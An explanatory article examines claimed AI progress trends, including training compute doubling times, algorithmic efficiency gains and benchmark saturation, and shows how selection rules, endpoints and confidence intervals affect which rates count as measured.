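# Which claimed trends in AI capabilities are measured, and which are impressions

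## How to tell a measured trend from an impression

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since about 2010, and people who follow the field often describe the improvement as a rate, such as a yearly drop in price or a doubling time in months. Researchers produced some of these rates by fitting a line to dated observations. But a rate can also rest on little more than a comparison of two memorable models or a general sense that progress is fast.

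A measured trend is a rate of change estimated from dated observations that were selected and scored by a stated rule. Any other claimed trend is an impression. It may well be correct, but nobody can check it in the same way.

Nine claims about the pace of AI come up often: that training compute doubles every few months, that algorithms get several times more efficient each year, that AI is running out of training data, that the price of a given capability falls tenfold a year, that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, that the length of tasks AI agents can finish doubles every few months, that progress sped up in 2024, that open models are catching up with closed ones, and that AI is speeding up AI research.

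### The basic terms

Most of these claims concern language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A token is the unit of text that such a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A reasoning model is one trained to work through long chains of steps before it answers, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A frontier model is one that was among the best on the measure in question when it came out.

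A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and treats each one as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

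A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by checking whether the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best is larger than the noise expected from a limited number of questions. By this index, nearly half of 60 benchmarks showed saturation, and older benchmarks showed it more often. Keeping the test questions private seemed to make little difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

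When a benchmark saturates, scores flatten near the ceiling whether or not models are still improving. Researchers respond by switching to harder tests, so a long series rarely stays on one test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls the result a "moving battery". One remedy is a composite index, a single capability score per model, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. If enough models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results indicate how much harder the new one is. Models that have never taken the same test can then be placed on a common scale. The units of that scale are a convention, so the scores alone don't establish that one model is "twice as good" as another.

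### Who picks the models

A time series of AI systems is a table with one row per model, giving its date and the quantity being tracked. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of AI models, has a series on training compute that lists each model's name, field, compute in FLOP, organization and publication date. An early row is for a small vision network from the University of Montreal, published in May 2010 and trained with 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP.

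Epoch AI has a written rule for deciding which models go into its database. It marks a model as "notable" if the model has over 5,000 citations, has over a million monthly users, advanced the state of the art on a recognized benchmark, mattered historically, or cost enough to train (over $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater). Staff can also add models at their discretion. The database held 3,545 models in June 2026. Its coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, and less prominent releases can take months to appear.

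The same database yields other samples, and the choice of sample affects the slope of the trend. Epoch's "frontier" models are those in the top 10 by training compute at release, and its "large-scale" models are those above 10^23 FLOP. The top-10 threshold rises as training compute grows. Because the 10^23 threshold is fixed, only the largest models exceed it in the early years, but fairly ordinary models exceed it later. A trend line fitted to the large-scale models will therefore tend to be flatter than one fitted to the frontier models.

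Trends in test scores are usually fitted either to all models or only to those that set records. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fits its growth curves to what it calls the frontier envelope, the highest score any model had reached by each date. This is a sensible way to track what the best available system could do. But a running maximum can never fall, and every release is another chance at a record, so a year with many releases can raise it even if the typical model hasn't improved. A line through all models tracks typical releases, but a wave of small, cheap models can pull it down while the best models improve.

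A rule for choosing which models to include can be clearly stated and still be odd. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI capabilities to the end of 2030 from a dataset of 32 models, but it fits its line to only the 10 with "gpt" in their names. Anyone can repeat that selection, and the chart does show all 32 models. But the line describes OpenAI's products, and one would have to refit it to the rest of the models to check whether it also describes the field.

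### From a straight line to a doubling time

On an ordinary chart, a quantity that keeps multiplying by the same factor looks nearly flat for years and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, it forms a straight line because equal distances represent equal multiplications. The step from 1 to 10, for example, is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Researchers take the logarithm of each value, fit a line to the results (usually the one that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points), and calculate the growth rate from its slope.

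Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. If the quantity grows by a factor of g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 3 times a year this is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or about 7.6 months. Growth of 10 times a year means a doubling time of 3.6 months. For something that shrinks, such as a price, the same formula gives a halving time, with g as the factor by which it shrinks.

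A logarithmic scale suits quantities that can range over many orders of magnitude, such as FLOP, prices or durations, but not percentage scores, which can't keep doubling because they are capped at 100. It also makes large errors look small. On a chart that spans ten orders of magnitude, a point that is wrong by a factor of two appears very close to its correct position.

### What the endpoints do

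A hypothetical quantity that grows from 1 to 64 in 48 months doubles six times, or once every 8 months on average.

Now suppose the analyst had stopped at month 42, when the quantity stood at 16. That is four doublings in 42 months, or one every 10.5 months. The extra six months of data raise the estimated growth from about 2.2 times a year to about 2.8 times a year. Over another four years, the slower rate would multiply the quantity by 24 and the faster one by 64. All of this arithmetic is correct, including that of someone who looks only at the last six months, sees the quantity go from 16 to 64, works out a doubling time of 3 months, and perhaps announces an acceleration.

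Fitting a line to all the data, instead of joining the two ends, helps somewhat. Suppose the analyst had nine measurements, one every six months, and the first eight lay exactly on the slower line, with its doubling time of 10.5 months. The best-fitting line through all nine would have a doubling time of 9 months. The final point still makes this much difference because points at the ends of a series affect its slope most. The analyst can't tell whether that point marks a real change of pace or a single unusual model until more data arrive.

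### What a confidence interval covers

Careful studies give a range for the rates they report. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that frontier models have gained 0.55 units per year on the composite index it fits, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The 95% means that if researchers repeatedly computed such intervals in valid applications, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An application is valid only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, including assumptions about how the researchers collected the data and chose which results to present. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists among the common mistakes reading a 95% interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true value.

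The interval covers sampling error, the variation due to which models or questions happened to end up in the data. Analysts often estimate it with the bootstrap. They draw a new dataset at random from the old one, allowing repeats, refit the curve, and do this many times to see how widely the results vary. This can't show that the analyst chose the wrong kind of curve, because every refit uses the same kind, or that the test lacks some important kind of task, because every new dataset lacks it too.

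METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is unusually open about what METR's confidence intervals leave out. METR measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and it calculates these intervals with a bootstrap over tasks and attempts. They reflect which tasks are in the test, but not the choice of curve or the noise in METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person. The analysis finds that estimates under reasonable alternative assumptions generally stay inside the published intervals, which is somewhat reassuring, although the intervals are very wide.

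An unrepresentative test is a harder problem. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of the second have wider uncertainty intervals because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that set. The report notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider set.

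Even the wider interval assumes that the questions are a fair sample of that universe, and often they aren't. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from easily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some of their items from such datasets. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Five questions to put to a claim

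1. Is there a dated series with a stated rule of selection? Without one there is no rate to examine, only a story about progress. A striking before-and-after comparison is a series of two points, and the person telling it probably chose them because they were striking.

2. Does the rate survive other endpoints and other samples? Climate science offers a good warning. Some researchers argued that global warming had slowed between 2001 and 2014. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, point out that in one temperature dataset, a randomly chosen 14-year period would have had less than a 2% chance of showing so weak a trend if warming had continued steadily. But nobody had chosen the period at random; it attracted attention because it looked slow. So they simulated 10,000 histories of steady warming plus random noise, and counted how many contained at least one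 14-year stretch that slow. The answer was 31%, and in a second dataset 73%. They compare the error to rolling two dice until both show a one and then declaring the dice loaded. Anyone who spots a fast year on an AI chart and tests only that year is doing much the same thing.

3. Does the rate survive another instrument or statistical model? There are many benchmarks for mathematical reasoning, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that if they all measure the same ability, their scores should to some degree converge. It seems reasonable to ask as much of trends. Agreement counts for less when the two instruments share questions or assumptions, since a flaw in the shared part will bend both results the same way.

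4. Did it predict data that came later? Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice* holds that one can judge a forecasting method only on data that played no part in fitting it. In the invented example, an analyst at month 42 would have forecast a value of about 24 for month 48, and the true value was 64. That is a clear miss, and useful to know about. If the analyst simply refits the line after each release, the line will always look good and nobody will have tested it.

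5. Does the measured quantity mean what the claim says? Researchers call this construct validity, and it is probably where the most goes wrong. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its authors pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Units cause trouble too. A model that scores 60% is probably better than one that scores 40%, but it doesn't follow that it is one and a half times as capable. And some well-measured quantities are inputs: a count of training FLOP can be accurate to within a few percent and still leave open how much more the resulting model can do.

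## The claim that training compute doubles every few months

Training compute is easier to count than ability, and researchers have estimated it for systems as far back as the 1950s. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known source of the claim, put the doubling time of the largest training runs since 2012 at 3.4 months, or roughly a tenfold increase every year. A later addendum put the doubling time before 2012 at about two years, close to the rate at which the number of transistors on a chip doubles under Moore's law.

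Training compute did grow exponentially, and it has continued to. But data from the next few years didn't support the 3.4-month doubling time, and larger samples now give a figure of roughly five to six months.

### OpenAI's 15 systems

OpenAI's chart includes only results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute. Fifteen systems qualified. The series runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained on two graphics chips (GPUs) in under a week, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind systems from late 2017 that learned board games by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

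OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. AlexNet used 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much, or about 1,740. The analysis included only systems that used a lot of compute. OpenAI separately listed some important results that had needed little, including the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero came out four months later and used nearly 20,000 times as much. The trend therefore applies to the systems that used the most compute, not to AI research in general.

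The last few points also strongly influenced the slope. A 300,000-fold rise is 18.2 doublings, and 61 months separate AlexNet from AlphaGo Zero, so joining those two points gives a doubling time of 3.35 months, almost the same as the fitted line. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered the same period with 31 systems and got 3.7 months. Leaving out seven exceptionally large systems from 2015 to 2017 raised the doubling time to 4.5 months, which lowers yearly growth from about 9.5 times to 6.3 times. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap a good deal, so this difference is only suggestive.

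Some of the other later data points were uncertain too. OpenAI put Google's 2016 translation system at 79 petaflop/s-days, but that figure includes a multiplier of about 32 to roughly account for the production version's larger dataset. Without the multiplier, it would be 2.5 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years but warned that past trends couldn't show how long. It also gave figures that can be used to estimate a rough ceiling. The largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. If compute grows tenfold a year and doesn't get much cheaper, the hardware for the largest run would go from $5 million to $1 trillion in a little over five years.

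### From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3

The next very large system to test the line against is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in late May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues describe it as the most compute-intensive model of that year. With a doubling time of 3.4 months:

growth = 2^(31 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 556

projected compute = 1,740 × 556 ≈ 970,000 petaflop/s-days

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, according to Jones on the blog *The Shape of Code*, so the projection was about 270 times too high. Compute had doubled about once in 31 months, not nine times. Sevilla and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the increase was even smaller, at 1.5 times.

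The projection starts from AlphaGo Zero, which may well have sat above the fitted line. But even if it was ten times above, the projection would still be 27 times too high. Errors in OpenAI's compute estimates probably don't explain the rest, since OpenAI aimed to keep them correct within a factor of two or three. A doubling time of 3.4 months is hard to reconcile with a miss this large.

The forum post *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* missed the slowdown in this trend. It argued that the trend had "held steady" because GPT-3 had reached the predicted range of thousands of petaflop/s-days, but AlphaGo Zero had already come close to 2,000 in 2017.

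Training compute kept growing, but a comparison that starts from an extreme system makes later growth look slow. From AlexNet to GPT-3, training compute rose about 630,000 times in 92 months, which is a doubling every 4.8 months, or growth of 5.7 times a year. Epoch AI later found that AlphaGo Zero and a sister system, AlphaGo Master, "single-handedly warp the trend" in frontier models, because including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. They helped produce both the very fast estimate of 2018 and the apparent stall that followed.

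### Re-estimates from larger samples

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to involve learning, report experiments, advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance by having over 1,000 citations. The choice was more subjective for systems from 2020 onward, which had had less time to collect citations. In their bootstrap, they also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two to allow for errors in the estimates.

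"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" found a doubling time of 5.6 months (95% interval 5.0 to 6.2) for 98 systems since 2010, or growth of about 4.4 times a year. It also fitted a separate trend to 16 very large systems from late 2015 onward, starting with AlphaGo, and found a doubling time of 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1). The researchers first picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. Other thresholds gave similar results, but the researchers said they weren't confident in the division and that the slower growth might be noise.

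By 2024 the sample had more than tripled, to 333 compute estimates since 2010. Epoch AI replaced the old definition of very large systems with its top-10 rule for frontier models. It estimated yearly growth rates for several samples, and the doubling times below are calculated from those rates.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 months |
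| Top 10 by compute | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Top 10, without the two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Top 10, with the two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times (2.8 to 4.1) | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.7 months |

Epoch AI summarized its estimates as growth of 4 to 5 times a year. Growth over the whole period was between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year whether the "top" group included 5 models, 20, or any number in between.

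The language-model row shows faster growth than the others, nearly matching OpenAI's original figure. Epoch AI attributes this to language models starting small and catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. Once they had caught up, around mid-2020, growth among the top language models fell to about 5x a year. For OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, the estimate is 10.9x a year, but it is based on five models and its interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x.

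GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 34 months after GPT-3, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the 5.6-month doubling time for the field as a whole gives the same figure to one significant digit. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time gives 3 × 10^26, which is 15 times too high. The 5.6-month rate was published a year before GPT-4 came out, so this counts as a forecast. However, the 2022 division placed GPT-3 among the very large systems, and a forecast based on their 9.9-month doubling time would have given 3 × 10^24, about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate.

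### Estimating compute that developers don't disclose

How much weight can GPT-4 bear as a test? OpenAI never published its training compute, so Epoch AI had to estimate it.

The preferred method is to count operations. For most language models a simple approximation works:

training compute in FLOP = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

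If the developer doesn't disclose the model's size or the amount of data, analysts can estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips achieved in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical share of 30% to 50% for large runs. The two methods can agree closely. For AlexNet, OpenAI got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 0.0058 from the hardware.

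When even the hardware is secret, analysts can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. This is clearly the weakest of the three methods. If a newer model scores higher because of better training methods, the comparison will tend to overstate its compute. These estimates are also useless for studying how compute affects benchmark scores, because they are derived from those scores, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such work.

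Epoch AI labels each compute estimate by its margin of error at 90% confidence. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Error in that estimate could therefore account for both the projection that was 15 times too high and the one that was six times too low. GPT-3 is a much stronger test because the miss was larger and the compute figure is far more certain.

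Errors in single compute estimates matter less in a trend fitted to hundreds of models, because many of them cancel out. They matter more for recent growth among the largest models, since there are few of these and their developers disclose little. If compute grew 5 times a year for four years, it would grow 625 times in total. A growth rate calculated from only the first and last estimates would then be 2.8 times a year if the last estimate were too low by a factor of ten, and 8.9 times a year if it were too high by the same factor.

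### The series in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Compute among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold in that time. The 90% interval for the growth rate is 4 to 6 times a year, so even the high end is well below OpenAI's figure of tenfold a year.

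The largest training run in the same summary is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3, which came out just over five years earlier, so compute grew 4.3 times a year. Growth of 5 times a year would have led to a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, but Grok 4 was still the largest known run in 2026. Perhaps nobody trained a model that large, or someone did and didn't publish enough for an estimate. The growth rate since 2020 is well supported, but the rate over the last year or so is much less certain.

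Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to need less training compute than its immediate predecessor. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that each earlier GPT generation was about 100 times larger than the last. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP.

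Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in post-training, developers refine it, partly through reinforcement learning. Most language models used to get about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could get more from improving a smaller model, and competition left it little time to do the same with a larger one.

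GPT-5 wasn't alone in this. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than 3 times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. At 5 times a year, training compute would have grown 56 times over that period. The trend continued among the models trained with the most compute, but those often no longer performed best. "Training compute grows 5 times a year" is therefore badly wrong as a description of the leading products in this period.

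The new methods also make it harder to decide what counts as training compute. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the compute behind the larger one. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem because the model has to produce huge numbers of attempts to learn from. Epoch AI set the AlphaGo systems aside in 2024 partly because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data. That reason for setting them aside gets weaker as language models also learn more from their own attempts.

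The usual figure also leaves out the compute used for experiments and for inference, which is the computing a model does when people use it. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and it thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once these are included. A reasoning model can use a great deal of compute on a single answer, none of which counts as training compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of each leading developer's total compute for research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). This avoids some of the problems above by not tying compute to a single model.

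Other measures of computing have also grown fast, though mostly by less than 5 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3 times a year), and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a while, because developers can use more chips per run and train for longer. Epoch AI estimated that among 63 frontier models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.7 times a year, training time 1.5 times and chip speed 1.4 times.

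The leading developers still have some room to grow by using a larger share of the available chips, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But as Epoch AI points out, once they use most of those chips, their growth will depend much more directly on how fast manufacturers can make new ones.

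## The claim that algorithms get several times more efficient each year

A newer model can be much more capable than an older one trained with the same amount of compute, because training methods have improved. Researchers measure this gain in algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. If a benchmark score took 10^22 FLOP to reach one year and 5 × 10^21 FLOP the next, efficiency doubled.

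People most often quote a rate of 3 times a year. That number is based on a dated series with a stated rule, so the trend is measured, but only loosely. Central estimates published since 2024 range from 1.6 to about 60 times a year, though they don't all measure the same thing. Part of the gain probably comes from bigger training runs and better data rather than a steady supply of new algorithms.

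### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

The simplest approach is to retrain newer models until they match an old one. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained later networks, mostly from existing open-source code, and counted the compute each one used before it did as well:

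compute = operations per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

By 2019 a network called EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations in each pass. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months, or grew by a factor of roughly 1.7 a year. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved by a factor of 11 over the same period.

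Hernandez and Brown ran the training themselves, so they knew the compute precisely, but small choices still changed the result. AlexNet reached 78.8%, nearly its final accuracy, after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30 times instead of 44. Changing how quickly the learning rate fell during training often raised the newer networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

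The choice of performance level can matter far more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu repeated the calculation for several levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only a model's first guess. The compute required to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, and for 80% it halved every 6.7 months. For 88% it halved every 0.67 months, or about 20 days, which would be a 250,000-fold gain in a year. Few models had reached 88%, so the trend at that level is probably based on very little data.

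Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fits one statistical model to the whole dataset, so the estimate doesn't depend on a single threshold. For about a hundred vision models, it estimates that efficiency doubled every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, the main source of the figure of 3 times a year. They gathered results for over 400 language models on two text benchmarks, WikiText (articles from Wikipedia) and the Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, had the necessary test result, date, number of parameters and amount of training data. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, so that a paper with many near-identical models didn't count too heavily.

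The measure of performance is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Ho and colleagues started from this one:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. A, B, α and β are constants. They then let the two error terms shrink with the calendar:

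L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date, Y₀ a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which the terms shrink. A later model then behaves like an older one with more parameters and more data. The time in which a given amount of data becomes worth twice as much is (β ÷ b) × ln 2, and the corresponding time for parameters is (α ÷ a) × ln 2. Since training compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add up:

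1 ÷ T(compute) = 1 ÷ T(parameters) + 1 ÷ T(data)

If data efficiency doubled every 12 months and parameter efficiency every 24, for example, compute efficiency would double every 8.

Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. Most versions omitted E, which they couldn't estimate reliably from their data. In their preferred version, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months and a wider range of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI reports a later recalculation on updated data that kept the central estimate at about 3 times a year but widened the interval to 1.5 to 64 times.

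Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better algorithms were worth about as much as using 22,000 times more compute. This figure is an extrapolation, and no new model in the dataset matched an old one with even 10,000 times less compute.

### What the language-model data can't separate

Developers tended to introduce better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time. This makes it hard to separate their effects with a regression, which is one reason the intervals are so wide. The formula also doesn't show whether newer models needed less data because their algorithms learned more from each token or because the tokens were better. Ho and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

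A less obvious problem is that the formula assumes all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their algorithms to the data and understates algorithmic progress. But good algorithms may also let developers succeed with less data, in which case the regression overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

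Some evidence suggests that this rate is overstated. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed and vary only the scale give a β of around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. The rate of progress in data efficiency is b ÷ β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole trend, growth of 3 times a year would shrink to about 1.13 times. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Still, Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

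### Gains that grow with compute

Experiments can avoid the selection problem, because the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts.

They began with ablations. In an ablation, a researcher takes a modern model, swaps one component for its older equivalent, retrains it, and measures how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Their model was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Most of the gains were small:

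- A newer way of encoding word positions saved a factor of 1.44.
- A newer activation function, the simple operation applied inside each layer, saved 1.17.
- Moving the step that keeps a layer's values in range to an earlier point saved 1.87, and simplifying that step saved 1.09.
- Replacing plain gradient descent with the AdamW optimizer saved 1.67.
- Different learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

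The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch to the transformer, gives 21.7 times, but the modern transformer as a whole was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough figures from other research for changes they hadn't tested: 2 times for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 times for better datasets and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These brought the total to about 76 times, and the estimate they were trying to explain was 290 times as large as that.

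They argue that scale fills most of it. The older design in these experiments is the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and that was standard before the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and fitted the same curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = K × C^(−s)

C is training compute, K is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. The exponent s was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. At equal loss, the compute an LSTM would need, divided by the compute the transformer uses, grows in proportion to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's efficiency advantage by about 2.4, even without any new algorithms.

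The other change that depends on scale is the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. For ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, the same increase calls for about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data. The older rule is less efficient, and the gap widens as training runs get bigger.

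Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the compute frontier of 2023. At that level of compute, the move from LSTMs to transformers increases efficiency by a factor of 352, Chinchilla rebalancing by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. Together, these changes increase efficiency about 3,360 times. The first two, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total increase in logarithmic terms.

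The experiments show that the slopes differ. The size of the gain at the frontier is much less certain, because the LSTM runs stayed below about 10^17 FLOP and the researchers extended the curves by roughly five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860 times, even when the curve is fixed to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs, since very few researchers have studied how to scale them.

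### Two doubling times from the same history

If gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on whose compute one has in mind. The first version of the paper, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* recounts it, put the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400 times for a developer whose compute grew with the frontier. For someone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout, it was 155 times. Over 96 months:

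96 ÷ log₂(21,400) = 96 ÷ 14.4 ≈ 6.7 months

96 ÷ log₂(155) = 96 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 13.2 months

The 6.7-month doubling time depends heavily on the start date, so it supports Ho and colleagues' 8 months less strongly than it appears to. The baseline is an LSTM of a kind available in 2012. Epoch AI takes a gain of about the same size from the same version and reports 2.23 times a year, a doubling time of 10.4 months. That rate implies the gain built up over about 12 years rather than eight.

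The latest version of the paper, from September 2026 or later, no longer includes the figures of 21,400 and 155. It stops at 2023 and gives a lower frontier total, along with a rough figure for 10^16 FLOP. The yearly rates and doubling times in the table follow from the totals.

| Version and period | Training compute | Total gain | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2017 to 2025 | Grows with the frontier | 21,400 times | 3.5 times | 6.7 months |
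| First version, 2017 to 2025 | Stays at 10^18 FLOP | 155 times | 1.9 times | 13.2 months |
| Latest version, 2012 to 2023 | Grows with the frontier | 3,360 times | 2.1 times | 11.3 months |
| Latest version, 2012 to 2023 | Stays at 10^16 FLOP | About 20 times | About 1.3 times | About 30 months |

The exact numbers changed in the revision, but the contrast remains, and the two big changes still account for most of the progress. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT FutureTech lab's summary of the first version, put their share at 91%. At the smallest scale, algorithms improved more slowly than hardware, which improves about 32-fold in a decade under Moore's law.

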